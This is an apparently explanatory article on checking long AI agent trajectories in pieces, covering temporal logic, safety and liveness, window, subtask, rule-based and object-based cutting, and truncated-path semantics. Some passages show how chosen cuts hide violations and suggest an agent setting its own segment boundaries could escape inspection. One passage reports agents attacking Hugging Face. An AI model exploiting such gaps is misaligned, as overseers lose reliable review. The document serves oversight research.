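# Checking long AI agent trajectories in independently verifiable pieces

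## What is an agent trajectory, and what does it mean to check it in pieces?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It can search the web, read and write files, run commands or send messages, and after each result it picks the next call. A single run may contain hundreds or thousands of calls. To check whether the agent behaved acceptably, a person, a program or another model has to read the record of the run, but beyond some length none of them can handle the whole record at once. They can instead split the record and check each piece on its own. This works for some rules, but a run can break others even when every piece looks fine. The methods for telling these two kinds of rule apart predate AI agents by decades and come mostly from formal verification, a branch of computer science that proves or tests claims about how programs behave.

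### The record of a run

An agent trajectory is the record of an agent's steps in order. Each step is one action, usually a tool call with its arguments, together with the result that the call returned. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026), a language for writing rules about agent runs, stores each step as the tool's name, the arguments, the result and the step's position in the run. In formal verification, a trajectory is called a trace.

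*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives each agent action one position in the trajectory and records the tool's answer as part of the call, so "the next step" means the agent's next action. The model's private reasoning is usually left out of the record. The monitors in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) read only user messages, assistant messages, tool calls and tool results, so they cannot distinguish two runs with the same messages and calls, even if the reasoning behind them was different.

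Take an office assistant that makes a run of eight steps:

1. log in
2. read a confidential file
3. summarise it
4. open ticket 7
5. refund $200
6. close ticket 7
7. refund $350
8. send a report to an outside address

A prefix is the beginning of a trajectory up to some step, such as steps 1 to 5. A segment is any block of consecutive steps, such as steps 4 to 6, so every prefix is also a segment. Most segments start after step 1, and a reader who gets only steps 4 to 6 does not know what happened in steps 1 to 3.

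### Properties and monitors

A property is a set of acceptable trajectories. For example, "nothing is deleted" is the set of all trajectories in which no step deletes anything, and the eight-step run belongs to it. Defining a property as a set avoids assuming anything about how the rule is written. Alpern and Schneider (1985) use this definition for programs in *Defining Liveness*, where a program has a property if every execution it can produce is in the set. Nobody can list every possible run of an agent, so in practice we check only whether the recorded run is in the set.

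Such properties cover more than the final answer. Elkoussy and Perez give the example of a clinical triage agent that skips a required check for contraindications. The agent has not done its job correctly, even if its recommendation is right. They also show two runs in which an agent gives the same answer to a question about code, but searches and reads files in one run and makes no retrieval call in the other.

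A monitor is a procedure that reads a trajectory and reports whether a property is satisfied, violated or still undecided. It needs the third verdict because it often works while the run is still going on. Bollig (2026) explains in *Runtime Verification* that the monitor then has only a finite prefix of the run and must allow for every possible continuation. Suppose the property is "nothing is sent outside after a confidential read". The monitor reports "undecided" after each of steps 1 to 7, because a later step may still break the rule, and "violated" at step 8, because no later action can undo the violation. If the property is "the agent eventually closes ticket 7", the monitor reports "undecided" up to step 5 and "satisfied" at step 6, whatever happens later.

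A monitor can be a small program derived from a formula, or a language model with the rule in its prompt, which is usually called a judge. Which one is suitable depends on the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorts rules by what a check has to look at: the current call alone, data from earlier in the run, how long ago some enabling event happened, or the meaning of free text. Its formal monitors can't decide rules about meaning, so a person or a language model has to judge, for example, whether the summary in step 3 is faithful to the file.

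### Why reading the whole run is hard

The longest agent runs, which give a reviewer the most to read, have been getting longer. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that the 99.9th percentile of the time its coding agent, Claude Code, works in a single turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same. Judges for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer through its screen, have to work through hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals in one run.

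A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Web pages, JSON data, error logs and repeated tool responses take up much of a trajectory. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) removes repetition and then shortens the longest outputs, starting with those from the least important steps, until the trajectory fits a fixed limit. This keeps the cost down, but a judge cannot find evidence that has been cut. *OSWorld-Pro* instead put the entire trajectory into a single request, and some models returned errors about the payload size, the number of images or the context window.

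Even when the whole trajectory fits, judges become less accurate as it gets longer. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed judges two trajectories for the same task and asked which was better. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and fell sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. It fell furthest for judges that read both trajectories together, which Wang and colleagues suspect is because their input is twice as long. It declined more gradually for models that scored one trajectory at a time. The judges included GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, which are no longer the newest models, so the length at which accuracy collapses has quite possibly changed. The kind of error has probably changed less. *AgentHorizon* (2026) describes how a judge may confirm that the requested output exists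 but overlook the one action that makes the run unacceptable.

A verdict on the whole run also comes only after the run is over, and by then the report from step 8 has already been sent.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an idea of how much checking can cost. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked into a July 2026 incident in which agents run by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them far too long to read through, and used roughly $400,000 in API credits. They still had to hand much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". That expense may perhaps be acceptable for a serious incident, but it is too high for routine review of every long run.

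### Linear temporal logic

To work out which rules survive a cut, we need a language that gives the rules an exact meaning. The standard choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. An LTL formula is built from statements about a single step, such as "this step is a refund", using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to later steps in the trajectory. A formula is true or false at each step, and a trajectory satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step.

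| Operator | True at a step when | Example in the eight-step run |
|---|---|---|
| next, X *p* | *p* is true at the following step | "Next, a confidential read" is true at step 1 |
| always, G *p* | *p* is true at this step and every later one | "Always, no deletion" is true at step 1 |
| eventually, F *p* | *p* is true at this step or some later one | "Eventually, ticket 7 closes" is true at step 1 and false at step 7 |
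| until, *p* U *q* | *q* is true at this step or some later one, and *p* is true at every step from here up to that point | "No refund until a ticket opens" is true at step 1: the ticket opens at step 4 and steps 1 to 3 contain no refund |

"Until" causes the most trouble in practice. It requires the second event to happen, so a run with no refunds and no tickets would violate "no refund until a ticket opens". It also doesn't restrict what happens after that event, so the formula is true even though the $350 refund in step 7 comes after ticket 7 has closed. Requiring every refund to fall within an open ticket takes a stronger formula.

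Most useful rules nest the operators. Elkoussy and Perez write G(search → F cite) for "after every search, the agent eventually cites something". The arrow means "if … then", and the G ("always") in front applies the condition at every step. The rule about confidential files is G(confidential read → G not(send outside)), which means that if a step reads a confidential file, neither that step nor any later one sends anything outside. Plain LTL cannot conveniently express "every ticket that the agent opens, it later closes", because it cannot refer to the same ticket twice when nobody knows the ticket numbers beforehand. Elkoussy and Perez therefore add variables that range over values found in the trajectory, such as file names or retrieved items.

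### Safety and liveness

Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist, described two sorts of property informally in 1977. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence σ, and write σ<sub>i</sub> for its first *i* elements. Their definitions, for a property P, come to this:

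- P is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside P, there is some *i* such that no continuation of σ<sub>i</sub> lies in P. Every violation becomes final at an identifiable point.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence α has some continuation β such that αβ lies in P. No beginning, however bad, rules out success.

"Nothing is deleted" is a safety property because a deletion stays in the record permanently. "The agent eventually closes ticket 7" is a liveness property because, however many steps have passed, the next one might still close the ticket.

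The definitions use infinite sequences, but an agent's run stops. Alpern and Schneider handle this for programs by letting a terminated program repeat its last state forever. The natural counterpart for a record of actions is to add endless empty steps after the last real one. For a finished run, this decides every claim that something eventually happens. If ticket 7 is still open at the end, for example, it stays open, so the claim that it is eventually closed is false. Extending a prefix or a segment in this way would be a mistake, because the end of the piece is not the end of the run.

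Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. The "until" formula about refunds, for example, combines a safety property, "no refund comes before the first ticket opens", with a liveness property, "a ticket eventually opens". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

Their proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense ones, but the argument also works without it. Given any property P, let S be the set of executions for which every prefix has some continuation in P. S is a safety property because any execution outside S has a prefix with no continuation in P, and every execution that begins with that prefix is also outside S. Now let L be the set of executions that are in P or outside S. An execution in both S and L must be in P, and every execution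 in P is in both, so the conjunction of S and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property if every finite sequence has a continuation in L. If a sequence has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) shows how to construct this split. It starts from a deterministic automaton for the property (a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the execution one element at a time) and builds one automaton for the safety half and another for the liveness half. That is closer to what you need to build a monitor, since many formal monitors are automata.

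The theorem means that an agent's run can break a rule in two ways. It can reach a point after which the rule can no longer be satisfied, which a monitor can in principle report immediately. Or it can end without having done something the rule required, which nobody can report earlier because the agent could still have done it. Elkoussy and Perez's system follows this distinction by checking each proposed tool call against the rules that a prefix of the run can violate, and leaving rules of the form "this must eventually happen" until the run is complete.

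### Three uses of checking in pieces

People cut trajectories up for different purposes, and a cut that serves one of them may be useless for another.

One purpose is to divide the work among several reviewers, or several copies of a model, who each take a segment at the same time. Each segment also fits into a context window. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes a similar method. It looks for safe places to cut a trajectory into consecutive batches between a minimum and a maximum length, assesses each batch, and then merges the assessments. The paper criticizes simpler methods for making arbitrary cuts that separate an action from the observation that belongs to it. Its own method also adds a sliding memory that gives each batch some context, so a batch does not have to be assessed entirely on its own.

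Early detection requires a verdict before the damage is done, so the natural piece is a prefix, meaning all the steps up to a given point. Elkoussy and Perez check the prefix together with the proposed call and let the call through only if it definitively violates none of the rules they can enforce at that point. In *Counsel* (2026), a collection of judges' verdicts on agents' steps, the judge of each step gets the information that the agent had at that moment, with no later steps and no verdicts on earlier ones. This suits live supervision, and after the run all the judges could work in parallel. However, it doesn't reduce the total amount of reading. If each judge of a 1,000-step run got all the steps up to its own, the judges together would read about 500,000 steps.

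The third use is to find where a run went wrong, which is harder than finding out that it did. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) reports that on the longest quarter of the trajectories in each of its datasets, models were 3.8 to 13.49 percentage points less accurate at judging single steps and 10.79 to 21.67 points less accurate at naming the first faulty step. One Gemini model lost fairly little accuracy when it could reason at length before answering. A verdict on a short segment narrows the search, provided that the fault lies within a single segment.

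Checking single steps can also improve a plain yes-or-no verdict. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge model with 14 billion parameters, shown only the request and the final reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of four types that leave the reply unchanged. It flagged the clean runs just as often. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those types and none of 100 clean runs. Planted faults in a scripted setting are probably easier to spot than natural ones, so the perfect score should not be taken as typical. The judge's failure without the steps is less likely to depend on the setting, because the request and reply contained no evidence of the fault.

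### What makes a check independent

Ideally, each checker reads only their own piece of the trajectory. A property is independently checkable, for a given way of cutting, when some check can reach a verdict on each segment without reading the others, and some rule, fixed in advance, can combine those verdicts into a verdict on the whole. For every trajectory, the combined verdict must match that of a perfect reader of the entire run.

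Usually the whole trajectory passes when every segment passes, but some properties need a different rule. For "the agent sends a report at some point", the whole passes when at least one segment does. The verdicts also have to be short. If a verdict could be a copy of the segment, every property would count as independently checkable, and whoever combined the verdicts would have to do all the reading. The judges in *Counsel* are independent only in a weaker sense, because they do not see each other's verdicts but do read what came before.

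We can cut the eight-step run after step 6, giving one reviewer steps 1 to 6 and another steps 7 and 8. Each reviewer applies the same two rules to the steps they were given.

| Rule | Steps 1–6 | Steps 7–8 | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing is deleted | pass | pass | pass |
| Nothing is sent outside after a confidential read | pass | pass | fail |

Although neither reviewer made a mistake, combining their verdicts in the usual way gives the right answer about deletions and the wrong one about the report. Whether the combined answer is right depends on whether the property is closed under concatenation, meaning that two trajectories that each satisfy it still satisfy it when joined end to end. The distinction between safety and liveness doesn't explain the difference, because both rules are safety properties.

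## Where can a long trajectory be cut?

The cut after step 6 was arbitrary, and it separated the confidential read from the outgoing report. A cut after step 1 would have kept them together. Nobody knows which steps a rule will connect before reading the run, so most methods choose cuts by something easier to find, such as a fixed length, the log format, the user's messages or the agent's current subtask. A method can also start from the rule and look for the pieces it needs.

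### Fixed-length windows

The simplest method cuts the trajectory into windows of *L* steps. This takes almost no work, and reviewers can check all the windows in parallel. With *L* = 4, the eight-step run splits into steps 1–4 and 5–8. A reviewer who sees only the second window finds a $200 refund but no open ticket, because the agent opened ticket 7 in step 4. A bad cut can therefore cause a false alarm as well as hide a violation.

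Overlapping windows help with events that lie close together. If each window shares *o* steps with the one before it, any *o* + 1 consecutive steps fall inside at least one window. Windows of four steps that overlap by two cover steps 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8, and the middle one contains ticket 7 from opening to closing. On a long run, overlapping windows of *L* steps multiply the reading by about *L*/(*L* − *o*), so an overlap of half a window doubles it. Overlap can also cause double counting. Step 5 appears in two windows, so a reviewer who adds up the refunds in each window gets $750 instead of $550. The confidential read and the report are six steps apart, so no window of four steps contains both, whatever the overlap.

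Many logs store a tool call and its result as separate entries, so a window measured in entries or tokens can end between them. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* argues that a model judging such a window may invent the missing part or penalize the agent for its absence.

### Keeping an action with its result

STITCH, the method from that paper, avoids most of these cuts with a simple rule. It marks each log entry *t* as a safe place to cut or not. The end of a tool result is safe, and so is the arrival of a new user instruction, but a point where a call is still waiting for its result is not. If the previous cut came after entry *t*<sub>*k*−1</sub>, the next one comes after entry

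*t*<sub>*k*</sub> = min( *A*<sub>*k*</sub> ∪ { *t*<sub>*k*−1</sub> + *L*<sub>max</sub> } ),

where *A*<sub>*k*</sub> is the set of safe entries at least *L*<sub>min</sub> entries after the previous cut. In words, you go forward by the minimum length, cut at the first safe point, and cut anyway if you reach the maximum length without finding one.

Suppose the log of the eight-step run has 16 entries, a call and a result for each step. With a minimum batch length of 3 entries and a maximum of 6, STITCH cuts after entries 4, 8 and 12. Every call stays with its result, but ticket 7's opening and its first refund end up in different batches. With a minimum of 5 and a maximum of 8, STITCH cuts after entries 6 and 12, and all of ticket 7 happens to fall in one batch. A "safe" cut is only guaranteed not to split a step. The forced cut at the maximum length can split one, for example when an agent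 has many calls pending at once.

A language model then evaluates the batches in a scheme that the paper calls map-reduce, after a pattern in data processing where workers handle parts of the data and a final stage combines their results. For batch *B*<sub>*k*</sub>, the judge receives the batch and a short memory *m*<sub>*k*−1</sub> of what came before. It divides the batch into subtasks, summarises each one, scores it from 1 to 10, and writes a new memory:

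(scored summaries, *m*<sub>*k*</sub>) = *f*<sub>map</sub>(*B*<sub>*k*</sub>, *m*<sub>*k*−1</sub>).

The final stage reads all the scored summaries, but not the log or the memories, and assesses the run as a whole, including whether the strategy was coherent and whether the agent repeated steps without making progress. Unlike in ordinary map-reduce, the batches can't run in parallel, because each needs the memory from the one before. The judge of the last batch can recognise the outgoing report as a violation only if the memory still mentions the confidential file.

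The evidence for STITCH is indirect because its purpose is to select training data. Before further training, Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open coding model, solved 26.6% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. It solved 34.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on filtered runs and 43.4% after training on data selected by STITCH. A model with 230 billion parameters improved only from 73.8% to 75.8%. STITCH also discards weak runs with a statistical filter before cutting, so these figures don't show how much the cutting rule contributed or whether the boundaries were in good places.

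### Cutting at user turns

In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide conversations between users and a coding agent into segments, each running from a user's message to the point where the agent calls a "finish" tool. They wanted to use real conversations to train a critic, a model that predicts whether a piece of work succeeded. Few conversations come with a clear outcome, and a later request may undo earlier work, so they needed to assign credit to units smaller than a whole conversation.

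Wang and colleagues infer these segments from production logs, which consist of timestamped model calls, each with the text that the model received. They sort the calls by time and start a new segment where the retained history changes abruptly, for instance because the software has compressed it, or where the set of tools changes. A finish call or, in rare cases, a final reply with no further tool calls marks the end. A boundary in the data may therefore come from a software upgrade rather than from anything the user wanted.

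This gave 151,837 segments from 38,241 conversations, or about four per conversation. The segments average 38,000 tokens, and the 90th percentile is 69,000. The critic reads at most 64,000 tokens and drops the beginning of anything longer, so more than a tenth of the segments lose their opening, which usually contains the user's request.

Cutting at user turns separates an instruction from the later turns in which it still applies. If a user writes "never push to the main branch" in the first message and the agent does so after the third, the third segment looks fine on its own. Cutting there also separates a piece of work from the user's reaction to it, because a complaint such as "that's not what I meant" opens the next segment. Wang and colleagues deal with this by also showing the user's next message to the model that labels each segment. A run that follows from a single request has no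 later user turns to cut at, so the eight-step run would probably be one segment, and so would an autonomous run of a thousand steps.

They checked the segment labels against outcomes. A language model had marked each segment for 24 features, most of them faults such as insufficient testing. Insufficient testing was associated with a success rate 21 percentage points lower on one coding benchmark and 14 points lower on another, but only 1 point lower in real use, a difference that could be chance. The best critic trained on segments from real use had an AUC of 0.69 when predicting whether the agent's code would survive into the final merged version. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. A critic trained only on benchmark runs had an AUC of 0.45. These results suggest that the segments are usable units for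 learning, but they don't show whether the segments begin and end in the right places.

### Cutting where the subtask changes

Within a single request, the natural places to cut are where the agent turns from one piece of work to another. *AgentPProf* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2026) presents a profiler, a tool that shows what an agent spent its time and tokens on, which looks for these points recursively. A language model reads the run, marks where the agent's responsibility changes, and gives each resulting interval a short name that starts with a verb. It then looks for finer changes inside each interval, and stops when an interval appears to be one coherent piece of work.

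The result is a set of intervals in which any two are either disjoint or nested. In one example, the whole run is "deploy git server". Within it, steps 4 to 14 form the interval "diagnose SSH access", and "verify web endpoint" begins at step 15. Nesting helps with checking because, if a rule connects steps in two neighbouring intervals, the checker can move up a level and read the parent interval, which contains both.

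Zheng and colleagues used two measures to compare their segmentation with 2,948 stages that people had marked in 405 runs of coding agents. B³ F1 measures how closely each operation's group in the segmentation matches its group in the human version. Boundary F1 gives credit only for cuts in exactly the same place. Both range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Grouping (B³ F1) | Exact boundaries (F1) |
|---|---|---|
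| Language model reading the whole run | 0.764 | 0.480 |
| Statistical method, no language model | 0.663 | 0.266 |
| Small language model, turn by turn | 0.650 | 0.257 |
| The log's own steps | 0.361 | 0.246 |

The model mostly grouped the operations as people did, but its cuts often fell in other places. This hardly matters for a profiler, because misplacing a few steps barely changes how many tokens are assigned to each stage. A check can depend on a single step, so I'd trust these boundaries less for checking. How finely a run should be divided also depends on who will use the pieces. According to Zheng and colleagues, most of the disagreement came from extra cuts inside a human stage, not from merging separate stages. On recordings of people's computer tasks, the same instruction produced cuts that were too coarse, and B³ F1 fell to 0.448, against 0.786 for a statistical method.

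Finding the cuts is also circular, because the model first has to read the run, or at least its prompts, commands and summaries of the outputs. This input averaged 29,754 tokens per run. The benchmark runs averaged only 8 to 52 operations. Zheng and colleagues also segmented 42 much longer development sessions, but they did so to see where tokens went, not to test the boundaries.

The intervals can reduce the amount of reading needed later. In one test, a judge ranked the operations in 220 failed runs by how likely each was to be the fault. It scored 0.502 when given the full runs, where 1 means always ranking the faulty operations first. When it first saw a profile and then opened at most five groups, it scored 0.455 and read 53% of the text. LongRCA Bench also uses segmentation to find faults.

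All of this depends on each task occupying one continuous stretch of the run, which is not the case when an agent switches back and forth between two tickets.

### Letting the rule choose the cut

When a rule describes a run as a series of phases, the rule can determine where one phase ends. *Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Singh and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to do this for robots. A behaviour tree is a plan built from smaller plans, with operators such as "do these in order" or "if this fails, try that". A temporal behaviour tree has the same structure, but its leaves are temporal-logic formulas, so it specifies what a run should look like. The operator Seq(T₁, T₂) means that the run can be cut, at a point the user doesn't specify, into a first part that satisfies T₁ and a second part that satisfies T₂.

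The method finds it by computing robustness, a number that measures how far a run is from the border between satisfying the specification and violating it. Zero or more means satisfied, and a negative number means violated. For "*x* is at most 3", robustness can be 3 − *x*. "Always" takes the lowest value over the steps, "eventually" takes the highest, and a sequence takes the best cut, judged by its weaker part:

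ρ(Seq(T₁, T₂)) = max over all cuts of min( ρ(T₁, first part), ρ(T₂, second part) ).

Suppose a coding agent is allowed to change at most two files per step at first, and more only in a later phase during which no more than three tests fail. In a five-step run, the agent changes 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6 files, and the number of failing tests after each step is 9, 7, 2, 1 and 0.

| Cut after step | First phase: 2 − most files changed | Second phase: 3 − most failing tests | Weaker part |
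|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −4 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | **1** |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −3 | 3 | −3 |

The best cut comes after step 2, so the run satisfies the rule with a robustness of 1, meaning the rule would still hold if every count were worse by one. A checker who had decided in advance to cut after step 4 would have wrongly reported a violation.

Robustness is less informative when statements are yes-or-no, as most statements about tool calls are. *Trace Repair for Temporal Behavior Trees* (Schirmer, Schitz and colleagues, 2025) gives such an event the value 1 if it happens and −1 if it doesn't. Many cuts then get the same score, and a near miss scores the same as a complete failure.

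The exact algorithm keeps a table with an entry for each combination of a part of the tree and a possible segment. For a run of *N* steps and a tree of size |T|, it takes time proportional to at most *N*³·|T|, which is manageable for a thousand steps if each statement is quick to evaluate. A language model could label every step once, and the algorithm could then work on the labels. But if a leaf needed a judgement about a whole segment, such as whether its work was thorough, the model might have to judge up to 500,500 segments in a thousand-step run.

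Schirmer and colleagues needed shortcuts to check their own data, flight logs with more than 20,000 entries. The first shortcut keeps one entry from each block of δ entries. It applies when the truth of the basic statements doesn't change within a block and the time limits in the specification are multiples of δ (with one further condition on "until"). If the shortened run satisfies the specification, so does the original, but the original can satisfy it when the shortened run doesn't. For example, a run of nine entries in which *p* is false three times, then true three times, then false three times satisfies "eventually *p*, and then eventually *p* again", because a cut can fall between two of the true entries. With δ = 3, the shortened run has only one true entry, which can't be in both parts. The second shortcut stops searching once it finds a good enough cut. Its verdict is always right,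 but the number it gives may be inaccurate. With these shortcuts, each log took 29 seconds or less.

The best cut is also the most charitable one, so it can hide what went wrong. In two of the eight flight logs, a drone was supposed to approach a ship at an oblique angle, but the algorithm assigned its flight to a different landing manoeuvre because the drone's heading fitted that one better. The tool described in *Demo Abstract* (Schirmer, Dauer and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports three alternative segmentations by default, with a verdict for each segment.

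A cut of this kind cannot separate anything that the rule connects, because the cut is part of the rule's meaning. But it works for only one rule, and finding it requires information from the whole run. It helps more with locating a fault than with dividing up the work of reading the run.

### Slicing by object

All the methods so far produce blocks of consecutive steps. But agents often work on several things at once, and then it can be better to group the steps by the object they concern, even if they aren't consecutive. Suppose an agent opens tickets 7 and 9, refunds and closes 7, and then refunds and closes 9. A monitor that ignores the ticket numbers raises a false alarm, because the refund for 9 comes after the closure of 7. If we separate the steps by ticket, each slice is "open, refund, close", which is a valid order.

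Rosu and Chen worked out the theory in *Semantics and Algorithms for Parametric Monitoring* (2011). A rule such as "for every ticket *x*, no refund on *x* comes after *x* is closed" has a parameter, *x*. The slice for ticket 7 keeps the original order of the steps but includes only those that name ticket 7 and those that name no ticket but matter to the rule, such as a login, which go into every slice. The rule holds for the trace exactly when the version without the parameter, G(close → G not(refund)), holds for every slice. Rosu and Chen proved that an algorithm can build all the slices as the steps arrive, without going through the trace once for each ticket, and that this makes it possible to monitor any property of this form.

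In the eight-step run, suppose the refund tool takes a ticket number and both refunds name ticket 7. Its slice, leaving out steps that are irrelevant to the rule, is then:

- step 4: open
- step 5: refund $200
- step 6: close
- step 7: refund $350

The violation at step 7 is obvious to someone who has both pieces, but the reviewer who had only steps 7 and 8 could not have found it, because the closure was in the other piece.

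Slicing works here because dropping the other steps keeps the remaining ones in order, but it can change which steps are next to each other. The rule "After closing a ticket, the agent's very next action is to notify the customer" means something else on a slice, where the next step is the next one that concerns the ticket, perhaps 50 actions later. Rules that limit the number of steps have the same problem.

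Slicing also loses the connections between different objects. The slice for the confidential file contains steps 2 and 3. Step 8 names an outside address but not the file, so it falls outside the slice even if the report quotes the file word for word. A limit on the total refunded across all tickets can't be checked from any one ticket's slice either. Slicing also depends on the identifiers in the log. In the run as first written down, the refund steps give only an amount, so no program could tell which ticket they belong to.

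### Who chooses the cut?

The checker chooses where to cut when it uses fixed windows, STITCH's rule or a temporal behaviour tree. It can then fit the cuts to the rule it is checking, and recut the same run differently if a verdict looks doubtful.

The logging system determines the boundaries when they come from sessions, context resets or recorded identifiers. These boundaries are easy to use and hard for the agent to influence, but the log may have been designed for other purposes. In one of Zheng and colleagues' cases, 102 of the 105 authentication operations were labeled only "run", a label they shared with 97 unrelated operations.

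Sometimes the agent sets the boundaries itself. In Wang and colleagues' work, it decides when to call the finish tool that ends a segment, while an agent that plans its own subtasks, as OneDayAgent does, sets the boundaries in advance. The agent has the best information about what it is trying to do, but setting the boundaries also gives it some control over its own inspection. If the office assistant declares a task finished after step 3, the confidential read is in one segment and the outgoing report in another, and both segments pass. This can happen without bad intent, because the agent may be wrong about when a task is finished. But STITCH and Wang and colleagues' critic both use segment scores to select training data. If the agent's boundaries affect those scores, training could come to favour boundaries that hide faults. This is a conjecture that these experiments didn't test, but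 I wouldn't want to rely on its being false.

A cautious checker can use the agent's boundaries to navigate the run but set its own boundaries for the verdict. One option that takes little compute is to cut the run into windows of fixed length *L*, starting from a random point that the agent cannot predict. Two steps *d* apart then fall into different windows with probability *d*/*L* if *d* is less than *L*. With windows of 100 steps, one pass separates two steps that are 20 apart 20% of the time, and three independent passes all separate them less than 1% of the time. Every pass separates steps that are 100 or more apart.

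## How do temporal logic and path semantics classify trajectories and parts of them?

Pnueli designed LTL for programs that run indefinitely, such as operating systems, so its formulas describe infinite paths. An agent's run ends, so at its last step "next" and "eventually" have no later steps to refer to, and the logic needs an extra rule for what they mean there. Segments are harder because a segment stops while the run continues, and most segments begin partway through the run. Logicians handle these cases differently, and a checker who picks the wrong approach can report the wrong verdict even after reading every step correctly.

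### The end of a finished run

LTL on finite traces, usually written LTLf, keeps LTL's operators and changes only how they behave at the end of the trace. "Always" covers the steps that exist, and "eventually" has to come true at one of them. "Next" has two versions, and whoever writes a rule has to choose between them. Strong next means "there is a next step, and *p* is true at it", which is false at the last step. Weak next means "if there is a next step, *p* is true at it", which is true at the last step. Suppose a rule says that after every failed call the agent's next step must be a retry, and the run ends on a failed call. The agent broke the rule under strong next but kept it under weak next.

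Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show why a finite logic needs both. On infinite paths, you can unroll "eventually" and "always" one step at a time with a single "next". At the end of a finite run, an unmet "eventually" should come out false and an unbroken "always" should come out true, so they have to unroll differently:

- F *p* = *p*, or strong next F *p*
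- G *p* = *p*, and weak next G *p*

We can also apply ordinary LTL to a finished run by extending it to an infinite one, as in the first section, but the extension can change which formulas are true. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) proves that formulas in a certain class are true on the finite trace whenever they are true on the trace with its last step repeated forever. This does not hold for all formulas. For example, "every step has a next step" is true of every infinite path but false of every finite one. A safer translation adds empty steps, labels the real steps "running", and rewrites the formula to refer only to running steps.

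### When the record stops but the run does not

LTLf assumes that the run ends where the record ends. Steps 1 to 4 of the office assistant's run are a truncated path, meaning a finite path that may end before the run does. *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths* (Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, 2003) addresses the same problem in hardware testing. A chip simulation often stops with a request still unanswered, either because the chip is faulty or because the test was too short.

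They define three ways to read a formula on such a path. In the weak view, a formula holds if nothing on the path has violated it yet. In the strong view, it holds only if the path already contains everything needed to establish it. The neutral view treats the path as complete and gives the same verdicts as LTLf.

| Formula | Weak view | Neutral view | Strong view |
|---|---|---|---|
| next *p*, at the last step | true | false for strong next, true for weak next | false |
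| always *p* | true if *p* holds at every step seen | true if *p* holds at every step seen | false on every finite path |
| eventually *p* | true on every finite path | true if *p* holds at some step seen | true if *p* holds at some step seen |

The weak and strong columns follow from how each view treats the empty path, which is what remains after the last step. In the weak view the empty path satisfies every formula, and in the strong view it satisfies none. "Eventually *p*" requires *p* to hold from some point. In the weak view *p* holds from the point just past the end, so the formula is true. "Always *p*" requires *p* to hold from every point. In the strong view *p* fails at the point just past the end, so the formula is false.

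Now take the rule "every ticket that the agent opens, it eventually closes". The example run has only one ticket, so G(open → F close) is enough. On steps 1 to 4, the three views work out as follows:

- **Weak:** The condition does not apply at steps 1 to 3, because no ticket opens. At step 4 the agent opens ticket 7, and "eventually close" is weakly true because the closure may still come. The rule holds.
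- **Neutral:** At step 4 a ticket opens and no step on the path closes it. The rule fails.
- **Strong:** The rule fails, but the open ticket is not to blame. It begins with "always", which no finite path can establish, so it would fail on steps 1 to 3 and on steps 1 to 6 as well.

This rule can never fail under the weak view and can never pass under the strong view. For "ticket 7 eventually closes", the three views disagree through step 5 and agree from step 6 on. Eisner and colleagues use the term "definitive prefix" for the shortest beginning of a run on which all three views agree. For the rule against sending anything outside after a confidential read, the definitive prefix is the entire eight-step run. The first rule has no definitive prefix, because the weak and strong views never agree on it.

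They also prove two facts useful for checking a growing log. A formula that holds strongly also holds neutrally, and one that holds neutrally also holds weakly. A weak pass on a path implies a weak pass on every beginning of it, and a strong pass implies a strong pass on every continuation. So if the weak check passes on steps 1 to 500, it doesn't need to be run on steps 1 to 300. Both facts are about paths that start at step 1, so they don't imply that a segment from the middle of a passing run also passes.

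Negation switches the weak and strong views, so "not *p*" holds weakly exactly when *p* does not hold strongly. A rule and its negation can therefore both pass weakly on the same path. Bauer and colleagues count this against the approach, since engineers expect exactly one of the two to be true. In the approach's defence, passing weakly means only that there is no evidence against the rule yet, and early in a run there may be none against either.

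Agent rules often lack a way to handle cancellation. Eisner and colleagues add an operator for it because their work comes from hardware, where a reset signal cancels a chip's pending obligations. A rule with a cancelling event holds if the run satisfies it as usual, or if the event occurs and the steps before it satisfy the rule weakly. If the user says "stop" while ticket 7 is open, the agent is excused from closing it, but not for a confidential report it sent beforehand. The operator also ignores everything after the cancelling event, so an agent that leaked the report after being told to stop would pass, and so a rule about leaks shouldn't have a cancelling event.

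### Verdicts that no continuation can overturn

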